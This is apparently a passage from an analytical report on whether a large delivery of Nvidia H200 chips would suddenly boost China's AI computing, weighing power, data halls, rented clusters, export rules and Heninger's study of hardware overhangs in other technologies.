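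Server prices are mixed evidence on whether power or chips were scarcer. According to CNA, sellers on the mainland asked more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server in October 2026 and more than 6 million for one with eight H200s. If the Blackwell server also holds eight chips, its price was about a third higher per unit of peak speed. A Blackwell chip does about 60% more computing per watt than an H200, so the premium could mean that power was scarce. But Blackwell's other advantages could also explain the premium, and H200 prices tripled in a year, which suggests that chips were scarcer than power.

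Several arguments favour a sudden jump, and they hold up unevenly.

China's electricity supply is its most familiar advantage, but it shortens the wait only where a suitable hall already exists. Huawei's first building at Horinger took 20 months even though the region had plenty of power.

Existing halls are a better argument because they change both the first opening date and the rate. Suppose that 200,000 of the 600,000 chips go into empty or cleared halls within two months, and a builder houses the rest at Colossus's speed. After six months, 350,000 chips are running and have done 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times as much as with new halls alone. After a year, 500,000 are running and have done 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The split is a guess, but it doesn't seem far-fetched, since 200,000 chips need only about 280 megawatts.

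Rented clusters skip nearly all the early steps and were probably the quickest route until November 2026, but the amounts in use look small. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports an estimate of about 12,000 Blackwell chips for the five Chinese runs with Blackwell traces. It puts Kimi K3 at 4,500 of these and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 3,000, both above Unemployment Labs' best estimates. The 12,000 chips equal only about 30,000 H200s in peak speed, and some were probably smuggled rather than rented.

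The new US rule limits a Chinese renter without a licence to the equivalent of about 750 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a Hong Kong company faces the same limit. National Law Review says that BIS, which issued the rule, will take comments until 19 January 2027, so the details could still change.

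Reinforcement learning can start on the first chips that are powered on, so the first improved model arrives sooner, but data halls don't open any faster. The gains from reinforcement learning also flatten too early for it to use hundreds of thousands of chips for long.

On this evidence, one well-prepared company could see a sudden jump, with a new model five to eight months after delivery. For China as a whole, the effect of 600,000 chips would more likely build up over one to two years.

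The existing growth in China's computing power would also hide part of the jump. At 16-bit precision, the 600,000 H200s have a peak speed of 593 EFLOPS, about 23% of the 2,592 EFLOPS that 24 Chasa reported for China's AI computing in September 2026. That total was growing by 146% a year, so the H200s equal less than three months of growth. The official total probably includes many old and idle chips, and the H200s would be a far larger addition relative to IAPS's much lower estimate of China's computing power.

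### Do other technologies jump when a limit is lifted?

The same dispute exists about AI in general. If a government stopped AI development for several years while chips kept improving, and then lifted the ban, developers could suddenly train with much more computing power, and progress might leap. Researchers call this unused potential a hardware overhang.

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for cases where an outside event interrupted a clear trend, which then caught up because a key input had improved in the meantime. He went through several hundred graphs from a database with 135 entries on cost and production and from 21 case studies of technological progress. He concluded that there are no good examples.

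The land speed record came closest. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get these engines until after 1958, and the first jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. Two years of very rapid progress followed, but the record never quite returned to its old trend before stalling again. Even in this case, the jump came about five years after the engines became available. Heninger notes that little money went into these cars, which may explain the wait.

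He suggests that overhangs are rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely, because investors and skilled people leave a restricted field, and because suppliers improve an input more slowly when they lose a big customer. Only the first reason fits China's case well. Washington replaced its ban on the H200 with a volume limit, and Beijing added its own limit. But Chinese developers kept their engineers and investors throughout, and Nvidia kept improving its chips for everyone else. The study is therefore better evidence about a general pause in AI than about a buyer short of chips.

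Readers challenged the result in the replies to *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, and one cited aircraft carriers. The Washington Naval Treaty limited warships until 1936, while aircraft kept improving. By this reader's count, the United States went from the equivalent of 7.3 large carriers when it entered World War II to 61.2 in 1945, more than eight times as many.

Heninger replied that the available data on navies could be wrong by more than a factor of two, and that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation. Another reader added that without the war, the US wouldn't have had over 30 large carriers in 1945, even if there had been no treaty. That objection is convincing about the cause of the growth, but the timing is still informative, because the growth took about four years even in a war economy.

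A reader who thought nuclear power does have an overhang described a similar pattern. If governments relaxed the rules, growth would be slow while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, and faster afterwards. Another reader suggested studying inputs that became cheap when a patent expired. Those cases would resemble a sudden delivery of chips more closely than a lifted ban on research does, but Heninger's study doesn't include them.

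The most useful objection for chips comes from a reader who argues that most technologies have a surplus of some ingredients at any time, and that rapid growth starts only when the last missing one arrives. By that reasoning, a delivery of chips causes a jump only if chips are the last thing missing. They may have been for DeepSeek in 2024, when it had a trained team, working methods and a network with room for 16,384 chips, but only about 2,000 installed. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would still need Beijing's approval, and many of them would then need a data hall.
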